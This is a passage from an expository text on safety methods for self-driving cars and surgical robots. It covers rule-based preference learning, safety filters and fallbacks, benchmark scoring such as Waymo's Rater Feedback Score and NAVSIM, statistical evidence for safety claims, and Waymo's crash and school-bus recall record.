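The 100% result follows from the mathematics and would hold for any participant. The other two methods did badly because their training data included only lawful driving. Adding 50 lawful–unlawful pairs to that data raised their results to 87% and 100%, but without a guarantee for other pairs. The three methods had similar accuracy on ordinary preferences, so the guarantee came with little loss of accuracy in these two scenarios.

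The way a rule is written can limit which preferences the method can learn. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two conditions and four compliant trajectories, where changing the weights produces only 7 of the 24 possible rankings. Writing the same rule twice, joined by "or", allows all 24 without changing what the rule forbids. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) find the weights by exact optimisation instead of random trials, but acknowledge that experts still have to write the rules.

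The method is less useful when every available path breaks a rule. All the scores are then negative, and the learned weights determine which violation counts as worse, which they can do badly. In the example, a weight of 4 on clearance means that spare clearance rarely affects a lawful path's score but a clearance violation counts heavily. A ranked rulebook is a better basis for choosing between violations because people set its order for that purpose.

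### Hazards the limit misses, and limits that freeze the machine

No filter can keep a blade away from an artery that the robot hasn't detected. A second sensor of a different type can help. The driving filter by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues brakes for any solid object that its radar detects on the planned path, even one the cameras don't recognise, such as a wall painted to look like open road. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also uses a separate safety layer, which brakes when the learned system misses an obstacle.

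Limits that are too strict can leave the machine unable to act. If an instrument must stay at least 5 millimetres from each of two vessels that are 8 millimetres apart, it has no allowed position between them. Reducing the limits to 3 millimetres leaves a 2-millimetre gap. A surgeon who can see the anatomy might reasonably accept the smaller margin, but an algorithm should not treat a preference for faster operations as permission to do so.

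Engineers can also vary a filter's strictness with the situation. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a filter for a small race car that becomes stricter when the driving policy is less confident. In early tests, the car matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter in the conditions it was designed for, and the safety of the strictest fixed filter outside them. This works only if the policy's confidence falls as danger rises, but a policy can be confident in an unsafe action.

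### Choosing a fallback

Many filters stop the machine when they find no other safe action. In one test by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, the policy planned a route into the oncoming lane, no allowed command remained, and the filter stopped the car. The simulator recorded this as a timeout, but on a real road, an oncoming driver might not have been able to stop. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which also checks actions as the car moves, turned some collisions into stops because it found no acceptable way to continue. The simulated runs in *Synergistic Simplex* ended once emergency braking stopped the car, so they don't show what would have happened next.

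Engineers therefore need to define a fallback for each stage of a task. The examples below are invented, and surgeons or traffic-safety experts would have to approve real ones.

| Situation | Risk of simply stopping | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Car in a motorway lane | A vehicle behind may hit it | Slow gradually and pull onto the shoulder |
| Car halfway across a junction | It blocks crossing traffic | Clear the junction, then stop |
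| Needle halfway through tissue | The tissue moves with breathing and pulls against the needle | Follow the movement gently until the surgeon takes the needle |
| Blade applying electric current | Heat spreads into nearby tissue | Switch off the current, then withdraw along the same path |
| Grasper holding a bleeding vessel | The grip may open if the motors lose power | Keep the grip and stop the other arm |

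The machine should check that a fallback exists before it starts an action it can't undo. For example, a robot arm that reaches the limit of its joints halfway through a cut may be unable to withdraw the blade along the planned path. In the rabbit operations by Yee and colleagues, the robot had to pass several separate checks before it could apply current.

### Handing over to a person

A handover works only if the person has time to understand the situation. Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres a second detects a closed lane 300 metres ahead. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 78 metres to stop, so it can wait 8.9 seconds before braking. If the driver needs 8 seconds to take over safely, the car can ask for help and still stop by itself if nobody responds. If it detects the closure at 200 metres, it can wait only 4.9 seconds, so it should start slowing down as soon as it asks for help.

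The limits should also stay active while the person takes control. Wang and Zhou found that cars closing on the vehicle ahead usually came nearer to a collision just after a takeover than just before it. Emergency braking could help during that period, if the driver can override it when steering away is safer. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it has to complete the fallback itself.

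In surgery, a person is usually present but may not be holding the controls. Until the surgeon takes over, the robot should keep its instruments steady and show what each one is holding, whether the current is on and which limit triggered the handover. The surgeon also needs to know whether the robot will release its grip when control changes. If it will, an assistant may have to secure any vessel it is holding first.

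## Testing a policy before release

Engineers usually test a policy in four stages, starting with the cheapest and least dangerous. Each stage can reveal faults that earlier ones miss.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model check | Scores that contradict human judgments | Whether a policy trained on the reward behaves well |
| Open-loop test | Bad plans in real recorded situations | How the policy copes with the results of its own actions |
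| Closed-loop simulation | Errors that build up over time, and collisions that follow from them | Problems the simulator doesn't model, such as tearing tissue |
| Physical trial | Delays, blurred cameras, weak brakes, the feel of real tissue | How often rare events go wrong, because trials are few |

A reward model or AI judge can look reliable in the first stage and still miss most threats. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether a planned path added a threat that the recorded driver had avoided. A small version of GPT-5.4 was right every time it reported a threat, but it caught only 8% of the threats. A far smaller model, trained on human labels, caught every threat in a very small test, and three quarters of its warnings were correct. Engineers should therefore report the share of dangerous clips that a judge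 catches as well as its overall accuracy.

### Waymo's dataset of rare scenes

Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset is an open-loop test built on human ratings. It contains 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each, filmed by eight cameras. Of these, 2,037 are for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. In a test segment, the policy receives the first 12 seconds and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It must then plan the next five seconds, which Waymo keeps hidden.

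To find rare scenes, Xu and colleagues defined 11 scenario types, including construction zones, cyclists, vehicles cutting in and debris on the road. Software searched driving logs for these scenarios, using automatic labels for objects, maps and movements. From one set of logs covering 6,391,012 miles, it kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those miles, or roughly 0.03% of the total. Waymo's challenge page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives 0.003%, but the mileage supports the larger figure.

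The search may have left objects out of the dataset if Waymo's own software failed to label them. Scenes that people picked by hand, or found by searching with a language model, only partly make up for this.

For each scene, labellers watch the whole video and decide what the car should do. They then mark the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is visible. The instructions require a frame in which the car has already begun to respond. Because the policy also receives the car's recent motion, early braking may hint at the danger. This makes the test a weaker check of whether the policy would have detected the danger without that hint.

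A prediction model then generates up to 64 possible paths from the critical moment. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and selects a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Raters choose three of these, at least one of which must show appropriate driving. Each path starts with 10 points and loses points for each fault.

| Criterion | Fault | Default deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision, near miss or other unsafe condition | 2 |
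| Legality | Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking | Braking unnecessarily, suddenly or too cautiously | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitating, or changing lanes without need | 1 |

A path with one safety fault therefore scores 8 by default, the same as a safe path that brakes needlessly and hesitates. Raters may deduct more when faults combine, and many collisions would also involve reacting late or breaking a law. But Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path, so a path with a known safety fault can pass under the default deductions.

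### The Rater Feedback Score

The Rater Feedback Score compares a policy's plan with the three rated paths at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. For a path with rating *s*, the plan earns

*s* × 0.1^*m*, where *m* = max[0, max(*e*₁/τ₁, *e*₂/τ₂) − 1].

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the plan's lengthwise and sideways distances from the rated path, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the tolerances. A plan within both tolerances gets the full rating, and beyond them the score falls exponentially. At each moment, the plan's score is the highest it gets from the three paths. The final score is the average of the scores at the two moments, with a floor of 4. Waymo ranks policies by their average score over the 11 scenario types.

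The tolerances are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways at 3 seconds, and 7.2 metres lengthwise and 1.8 metres sideways at 5 seconds. They apply when the rated path starts at 11 metres a second or faster. At lower starting speeds they shrink, to half these values below 1.4 metres a second.

Suppose a car starts fast enough for the full tolerances to apply, and its plan is close to a path rated 10 and far from the other two rated paths. At 3 seconds the plan is 4.8 metres too far forward, which is 1.2 times the 4-metre tolerance. So *m* is 0.2, and the plan scores 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.31. At 5 seconds it is within tolerance and scores 10, so its average score is 8.15.

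If the car had started almost from rest, the lengthwise tolerance at 3 seconds would be only 2 metres. The same 4.8-metre error would make *m* 1.4 and reduce the 3-second score to 0.40, so the average would be 5.20 even with a score of 10 at 5 seconds.

Tolerances this wide can hide a crash. In the earlier example, the driver stops 2 metres behind a queue. A plan that stops 3 metres further forward hits the queue, but at full scale it is within tolerance at both moments and can score 10.

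### Does the score measure good driving?

Across 19 leaderboard submissions, Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the Rater Feedback Score and average distance error. WayNet, for example, had one of the lowest distance errors but was rated well below most other submissions. The two metrics capture different things, but these results don't show which better reflects driving quality.

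In a simulator experiment reported in the paper's supplement, Xu and colleagues made a simulated car follow rated paths while other road users reacted to it, and measured collisions, progress and departures from the road. The path with the highest Rater Feedback Score was also the best by these measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path with the lowest distance error. They conclude that the score is a reliable proxy for closed-loop safety. That goes beyond the evidence, because the car followed fixed paths, whereas a policy on the road keeps replanning and has to deal with its own earlier errors.

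The minimum score of 4 is a more serious weakness. In one scene, a policy turned right when all three rated paths turned left, and scored 4. A plan to pull over safely where no rated path went would get the same score as a plan to drive into a pedestrian. If the 11 scenario types were equally common among the 1,505 test scenes, replacing one perfect plan with a fatal one would lower the final score by 6 / 1,505, or about 0.004.

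Descriptions of the floor also differ. Xu and colleagues apply it to every plan. Waymo's challenge page applies it only to plans outside the tolerances, and *SUV* (2026), which describes a policy tested on the dataset, also makes it conditional. If the floor is conditional, a plan that closely follows a path rated 2 scores 2, which is less than a plan that misses all three paths would score.

Sun and colleagues developed an alternative called FluidTest, in which people compare a plan with the recorded driving and decide whether the plan adds a threat. They applied it to 151 of Waymo's validation scenes. Plans from their reimplementation of Poutine added at least one threat in 65% of scenes, and plans from RAP, another high-scoring policy, did so in 51%. Even among the plans with the highest Rater Feedback Scores, 40% added a threat. One plan failed to yield to a cyclist but scored 10, because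 raters had given 10 to a path that also failed to yield.

Annotators flagged every plausible added risk, using a list of 32 threats that includes poor driving quality, so these percentages are not crash rates. For Poutine, 33% of plans had a quality fault and 17% had a collision threat. The judgments also take training, since the three researchers who labelled the scenes agreed well with each other but the two other annotators were less consistent. Even so, a collision threat in about one plan in six is far more than one would expect from a score near 8.

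### The leaderboard in late 2026

Waymo held no formal competition in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. Teams may submit only six times every 30 days, which makes it harder to tune a policy to the hidden test. The best published scores have risen slowly since Poutine's 7.986 in 2025.

| Policy | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|
| Poutine | 7.986 |
| RAP | 8.043 |
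| DriveMA | 8.079 |
| GGDriver | 8.110 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adaptive guidance | 8.135 |

The top result comes from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). The Alpamayo model writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, and the reasoning is often wrong. Seo and Joa left the model unchanged and trained a small controller to adjust how strongly the reasoning affects the plan.

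*GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller policy that examines the parts of the camera image along each candidate path. The paper classes this policy as pure imitation learning, but the part that chooses among the candidates was trained on Waymo's human ratings.

These two policies differ by 0.025 points, about what a policy would lose if six of its perfect plans got the floor score instead. That gap is too small to show which policy is safer. Both score about as well as the recorded driving, for which Lu and colleagues measured 8.13 on a different set of scenes. Similar scores don't make the policies as safe as the recorded drivers, who by definition avoided the added threats that FluidTest counts.

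### Scores from written rules

NAVSIM's formula needs no raters, but it requires the position of every other road user. Xu and colleagues point out that tracking each one is impractical for something like a flock of birds.

The best policies have also nearly reached the top of the scale. GGDriver scores 94.2 and human drivers score 94.8, so we can learn little from the remaining differences. Zhu and colleagues found that plans failed the comfort check in only 0.14% of evaluations. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, one policy had several candidates tied for the highest score, even though some wobbled more than others.

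NAVSIM's second version adds rules for driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping. Yang and colleagues explain that it also adds a second stage, in which the policy plans again from artificial views that depend on where its first plan led. GGDriver scores only 48.6 on this test. Reinforcement learning had raised the smaller ReCogDrive policy's score on the original NAVSIM by 4.2 points, but the policy's two-stage score went from 27.8 to 27.0, which could be chance. Its first-stage score for comfort across successive plans fell from 76 to 33.

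### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

Benchmark scores predict closed-loop driving results to some extent. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that its scoring formula tracked closed-loop results better than an older open-loop score did, and *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the two-stage version correlated strongly with them. For general vision-language models, the correlation depends on the skill tested, so a model that explains traffic well may still drive badly. In *DriveHierarchy* (2026), the rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.66 for identifying what is in a scene, 0.60 for combining that information, and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning.

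A correlation across many policies mostly shows that a test can separate weak policies from strong ones. Before a release, engineers need to know whether an update is better than the version already in use, which is harder to tell. *ContinualDrive* (2026) examined 12 updates to a learned driving planner. Open-loop distance error ranked the updates in a similar order to closed-loop tests, with a correlation of 0.77. But a rule that approved any update with a lower distance error than the original planner would have released six, even though all 12 did worse than the original on all four closed-loop measures. Some of those declines were small enough to be due to chance.

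A policy can also score well on open-loop tests and still drive poorly. One policy in *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) scored 90.5 on NAVSIM but succeeded on only 31% of Bench2Drive's 220 simulated routes. Besides being closed-loop, Bench2Drive differs from NAVSIM in that each route is built around a difficult event and the images come from a simulator.

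Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of replanning more cleanly. They had found that reinforcement learning helped or harmed Qwen-Drive depending on how the simulator carried out its plans. When they held the policy to its first plan, changing how the simulator carried out that plan altered the score by only about half a point out of 100. The difference was large only when the policy made a new plan every half second, so a test of single plans would miss it.

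Closed-loop scores need checking too, because policies with similar scores can drive differently. In *WorkIng* (2026), a test of driving through motorway work zones, two policies' overall scores differed by just 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. One got further along its routes by driving more aggressively, while the other committed fewer infractions for the distance it covered. An average can also hide poor performance on hard scenes. The best policy in *PlanWAM* (2026) completed 53.7% of the route on average, but 87.6% on easy scenes and only 37.2% on the most extreme ones.

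Measurements may not carry over from one test to another. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that the usual comfort limits come from expert driving sampled ten times a second, and questions whether they still measure comfort in a closed-loop simulator. For example, a car that never moves would meet any limit on jerkiness.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a closed-loop simulator and a "Critic" that evaluates the company's driving software. The driving software, simulator and Critic share one underlying AI model, so improvements in one can help the others. But if the model gets a rare object wrong, the driving software may make a mistake that isn't penalized in simulation or flagged by the Critic. Engineers can reduce this risk by having people review a sample of runs and by repeating some scenes in an independent simulator.

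Physical trials can then begin on a closed track, where engineers can use inflatable cars and dummy pedestrians, and continue on public roads with a trained supervisor. Track tests show whether the real brakes and sensors behave as they do in the simulator. If they don't, engineers should correct the simulator and repeat the earlier tests, because those results depended on the wrong brake or sensor behavior.

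### Testing surgical robots

Surgical tests move from simulators to artificial models of the body, called phantoms, then to dead tissue and live animals.

| Setting | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Thousands of repeatable attempts | Realistic stretching, tearing and bleeding |
| Phantom | The real robot, camera and instruments | Living anatomy and its variation |
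| Dead tissue | Real texture and resistance to cutting | Blood flow, breathing and healing |
| Live animal | Bleeding, movement, heat damage and recovery | Human anatomy and disease |

In *SurgVLA-Bench*, Sun, He and colleagues (2026) built a simulator test for vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and output robot movements. They trained four such models on more than 800 simulated recordings and gave each 50 attempts at eight tasks.

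| Task | OpenVLA | π₀ | π₀.₅ | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up gauze | 36% | 76% | 78% | 0% |
| Pick up a needle | 2% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Touch tissue with a cautery tool | 76% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick up gauze among other objects | 8% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Pick up a needle among other objects | 2% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Clip the correct part of a vessel | 72% | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Move an object to a set place | 0% | 56% | 12% | 0% |
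| Place gauze on a bleeding site | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

None of the models, which date from 2024 and 2025, did well on every task, and the best result on the last task was one success in 50 attempts. Results depended heavily on the training method. SmolVLA never picked up the gauze after training on several tasks together, but succeeded 82% of the time after training on that task alone.

Even a perfect result on this test would be weak evidence of safety. An attempt counts as a success if the robot finishes within a set number of steps, so the success rate doesn't show whether it scraped the liver on the way. The simulator also handles soft objects poorly, so Sun and colleagues programmed the gripper to attach to an object whenever its position and movement met certain conditions. They based the conditions on real experiments, but because the gripper attaches automatically, the test can't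 measure how hard it squeezes.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University are making digital replicas of operating rooms from recordings of real ones. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) describes a talk by the computer scientist Mathias Unberath about a humanoid robot that clears away bottles and other objects after an operation. His team tried many variations of the task in the replica, then ran a chosen version of the software on a real robot in a mock operating room. The replica can show what the robot's cameras would see from different positions, so researchers can test whether poor lighting or a badly placed trolley disrupts it.

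Clearing a room is much easier than operating. Unberath also showed a robot performing part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig, and he argues that more autonomy changes the evidence needed. Engineers can measure how accurately a robot follows a fixed plan. A robot that chooses its next action must also be tested on the range of anatomy and events it may encounter, and one successful operation covers very little of that range.

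Shahid and colleagues found that success in simulation poorly predicts physical success in surgery. Offline error was also misleading in the rabbit study. Researchers should therefore test several candidate policies on a phantom, since the best one in simulation may not be the best on the real robot.

### Building a test set of rare and adversarial cases

Rare situations can account for most of the risk. Suppose 0.03% of driving situations are difficult, and a policy fails in 10% of those but only 0.001% of ordinary ones. The difficult situations then cause about three quarters of all failures, but a random sample of 1,000 situations would probably contain none of them.

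Engineers need a random test sample to measure how the policy performs in normal use and a targeted test set to find out how it fails. They shouldn't report the failure rate on the targeted set as if it were the rate on the road or in the operating room.

A targeted set can start with recorded takeovers, near misses, incident reports and cases that experts have seen go wrong. It should draw on the failures of more than one policy, because a set built from one policy's failures would miss many of another's. In the FluidTest study, Sun and colleagues compared the scenes in which five strong policies scored zero on NAVSIM and found an overlap of only 17% to 44% between policies.

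Engineers can test a policy by changing one detail of a scenario at a time. In a simulated junction, they might make a cyclist appear from behind a van at 30 metres, then 25, then 20, until the policy fails. In a surgical phantom, they might move an artery closer to the cutting line, add smoke or dim the light. Search software can speed this up by looking for the combination of details that leaves the smallest safety margin. Reviewers should remove impossible cases, such as a cyclist who appears too late for any driver to stop, or use them only to check that the car brakes as hard as it can.

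Every dangerous test case should be paired with a nearly identical harmless one, such as a cyclist waiting at the kerb instead of riding into the road. Otherwise a policy could pass the tests by stopping for everything.

The test cases also have to stay out of training. Engineers should put all the data from a given drive, patient or animal in either the training set or the test set, because two clips from the same operation show the same anatomy. As with reward-model checks, they need new test cases once they have trained on the old ones.

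### Reporting harm beside preference

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer one policy to another. Every comparison counts equally, however bad the outcome. Suppose raters compare a new driving policy with the old one in 1,000 simulated scenes. They prefer the new policy in 700 because it brakes more smoothly, but it hits a pedestrian in four scenes, while the old policy never does. Those four collisions lower the win rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

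Combined scores can hide harm in the same way. Seo and Joa tested four settings of Alpamayo in closed-loop simulation on 300 scenes and reported collisions separately.

| Effect of the written reasoning | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 21 | 0.638 |
| Half strength | 254 | 10 | 0.691 |
| Full strength | 252 | 13 | 0.695 |
| Adjusted by the controller | 262 | 7 | 0.712 |

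Full strength ranked slightly above half strength on the combined score, although it caused more collisions (13 versus 10). That difference could easily be chance, but a reader who saw only the combined score wouldn't know to check whether full strength is less safe.

A test report should therefore give the win rate for each criterion, then the number of collisions, tissue injuries, near misses and interventions, with the number of attempts beside each count. It should list severe harms separately from minor ones. It should also say how often the policy finished the task, since a robot that never moves causes no harm. Zhu and colleagues likewise recommend tracking safety-critical failures and reporting progress together with the safety constraints that affect its score.

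Engineers can also set a release rule before they see the results. For example, if a new policy causes serious harm in any scene that the old one handled safely, experts must find the cause before the policy moves to the next stage, whatever its win rate.

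## Showing that a deployed system is safe

Tests before release cover only a small part of what a self-driving car or surgical robot will encounter in use. Real trips and operations provide more evidence, but it builds up slowly when serious harm is rare.

### How much evidence a safety claim needs

If each operation fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

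*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

SRT-H succeeded on all eight test gallbladders, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still complete eight in a row without a failure one time in 20. The bound is 63% for Yee and colleagues' policy, which moved the instruments in three live rabbits.

When *n* is large, the bound is close to 3/*n*. Showing that a robot fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 operations therefore takes about 3,000 operations without a failure. The same formula works for deaths per mile. The US road death rate was 1.02 per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a press release from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety. To show a lower rate, a company would have to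 drive

3 / (1.02 / 100 million) ≈ 294 million miles

without a death. Each death raises the requirement, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one death and 6.3 after two. Small improvements are much harder to show. If a car's true death rate were 20% below the national one, it would need roughly 6.6 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating the difference.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and its cars had been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that the Waymo was not being blamed. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, and another car then struck and killed the rider, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in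 fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). With two deaths, the upper bound on the death rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the national rate.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. But the data are too limited for a firm conclusion either way. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need to drive a billion miles before anyone knew how its death rate compared.

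### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is stronger. The table shows crashes per million driverless miles through June 2026, from Waymo's published figures for Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It includes crashes that were other drivers' fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
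|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row implies about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. A count that small could vary a lot by chance, but if the benchmark is right, the true reduction is still probably between 85% and 99%.

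Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. They included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense parts of a city. They also raised the any-injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this increase, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

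A study from outside the company reached a similar conclusion by a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. On this basis, driverless Waymos had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49.

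The injury figure should be read with some caution because nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. The level of injury was unknown in another seven crashes, and if all seven caused injuries, the injury reduction would be about 72%. The study also relied on Waymo for the number of miles driven.

In San Francisco, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 47% below the human benchmark of 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues give for the whole urban area, and 90% below Waymo's own adjusted benchmark of 6.71. The lower benchmark includes quieter suburbs and doesn't account for unreported crashes, so it is probably too low for a taxi service in the city. The higher one depends on how well the researchers modelled local risk, so the size of Waymo's advantage is uncertain.

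#### What critics dispute

Some disputes are about which human drivers to compare self-driving cars with. The group Impact NYC claims that Waymo has a higher rate of serious and fatal crashes than New York's for-hire drivers. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the claim. Waymo says that no public data allow a reliable comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car could beat that benchmark and still drive worse than a careful person.

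Koopman also objects that most of the miles come from places with fairly good driving conditions, which leaves snow and hurricanes largely untested. The results are also weak evidence about other companies' safety. Cruise, a former competitor, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to count in the IIHS study, but nobody outside the company could calculate a crash rate without its mileage. Companies still don't have to report their miles nationally, which IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) criticises as an obstacle to continuous monitoring. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says there is "no common yardstick" for comparing safety claims.

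Crash rates don't measure fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes with an injury or airbag deployment and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor in five of its 64 driverless crashes and possibly in another five. A low share of blame is reassuring, but a careful driver also avoids some crashes that would be someone else's fault.

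These records cannot show whether preference learning made the cars safer, because they measure a whole system of sensors, maps, written rules, learned policies, safety limits and remote staff. To isolate the effect of preference learning, a company would have to run two versions of the system that differed only in that training. If preference learning cut injury crashes by 10% from Waymo's current rate, each version would need to drive about 1.1 billion miles for a 50% chance of a statistically significant result. Closed-loop tests on identical scenes are a more practical way to look for such an effect.

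### The cars that passed school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on while children could still be crossing.

The fault came from a conflict between two reasonable rules. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software included features to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The problem began when a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way. The rule about staying stopped should have ranked above the rule about not blocking buses.

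Waymo broadly deployed the release in mid-September. Its monitoring flagged the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its own inquiry on October 17 after a media report. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped. By then the cars had received 12 citations linked to the fault, though Waymo reported no collisions.

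In December, Waymo announced a formal recall, which consisted of a software update it had already installed. The company said the fix was sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

But Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. A policy trained to copy those drivers, or to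 maximize a reward fitted to their choices, would have learned to pass it too.

Austin's school district documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had completed the fix. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school bus citations since March. The lack of citations may reflect a real improvement, but schools close for much of the summer and not every violation leads to a citation.

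A system with a fault like this can still have a low crash rate, because most illegal passes hurt nobody. Safety records should therefore count violations of important rules as well as injuries.

### From animals to patients

Shahid and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of applied studies of surgical robots that learn reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation aligned with regulations. Researchers have to fill these gaps before a robot that has worked in animals can operate on people.

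A sensible first step is a larger animal study with a fixed version of the software, several surgical teams and weeks of follow-up. In the first human trial, the robot can perform one limited, reversible task, such as moving the camera, while an experienced surgeon stays ready to take over. In the United States, researchers generally need approval from both the FDA and an ethics board before testing a device that poses a serious risk to patients. Early trials often start with about ten people. Ten operations without a failure would still leave a 95% upper confidence bound of 26% on the failure rate, so such a trial can expose obvious problems but can't establish that serious harm is rare.

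Later trials can add harder steps and compare the robot with surgeons working without it. Researchers should assign patients at random, because surgeons might otherwise give the robot the easiest cases. Researchers should also decide in advance which outcomes to count.

| Outcome | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Injury to a duct, vessel or organ | It is the most direct evidence of harm |
| Bleeding, leaks, infection, repeat surgery and death | Some complications appear days or weeks after a neat-looking operation |
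| Takeovers and near misses | A surgeon's rescue can hide the robot's error |
| Tasks the robot couldn't start or finish | Leaving them out inflates the success rate |
| Time under anaesthetic, pain and recovery | A safe robot may still be worse for the patient |

Suppose a robot removes 100 gallbladders with no injuries, but surgeons take over 12 times to prevent an injury. The trial is evidence that the robot and surgeon are safe together, but not that the robot would be safe alone or with a surgeon who supervises several operations at once.

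Trials need many more patients to measure rare injuries. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. To show that a robot's rate is lower, researchers would need about 1,000 operations with no such injury. Few trials before approval are that large, so monitoring has to continue once hospitals use the robot.

### Rules before and after release

The FDA regulates surgical robots as moderate-risk devices. Most reach the market by showing equivalence to an earlier device, but five of the 49 that Lee and colleagues studied had no suitable predecessor and went through a separate risk review. One weakness of the equivalence route is predicate creep, in which small differences between each device and the last add up to a much more complex machine. Lee and colleagues report speculation that robots at the two highest levels of autonomy may instead face the FDA's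 strictest route, which often takes far more time and money. The FDA's draft guidance of September 2026 doesn't cover autonomous robots.

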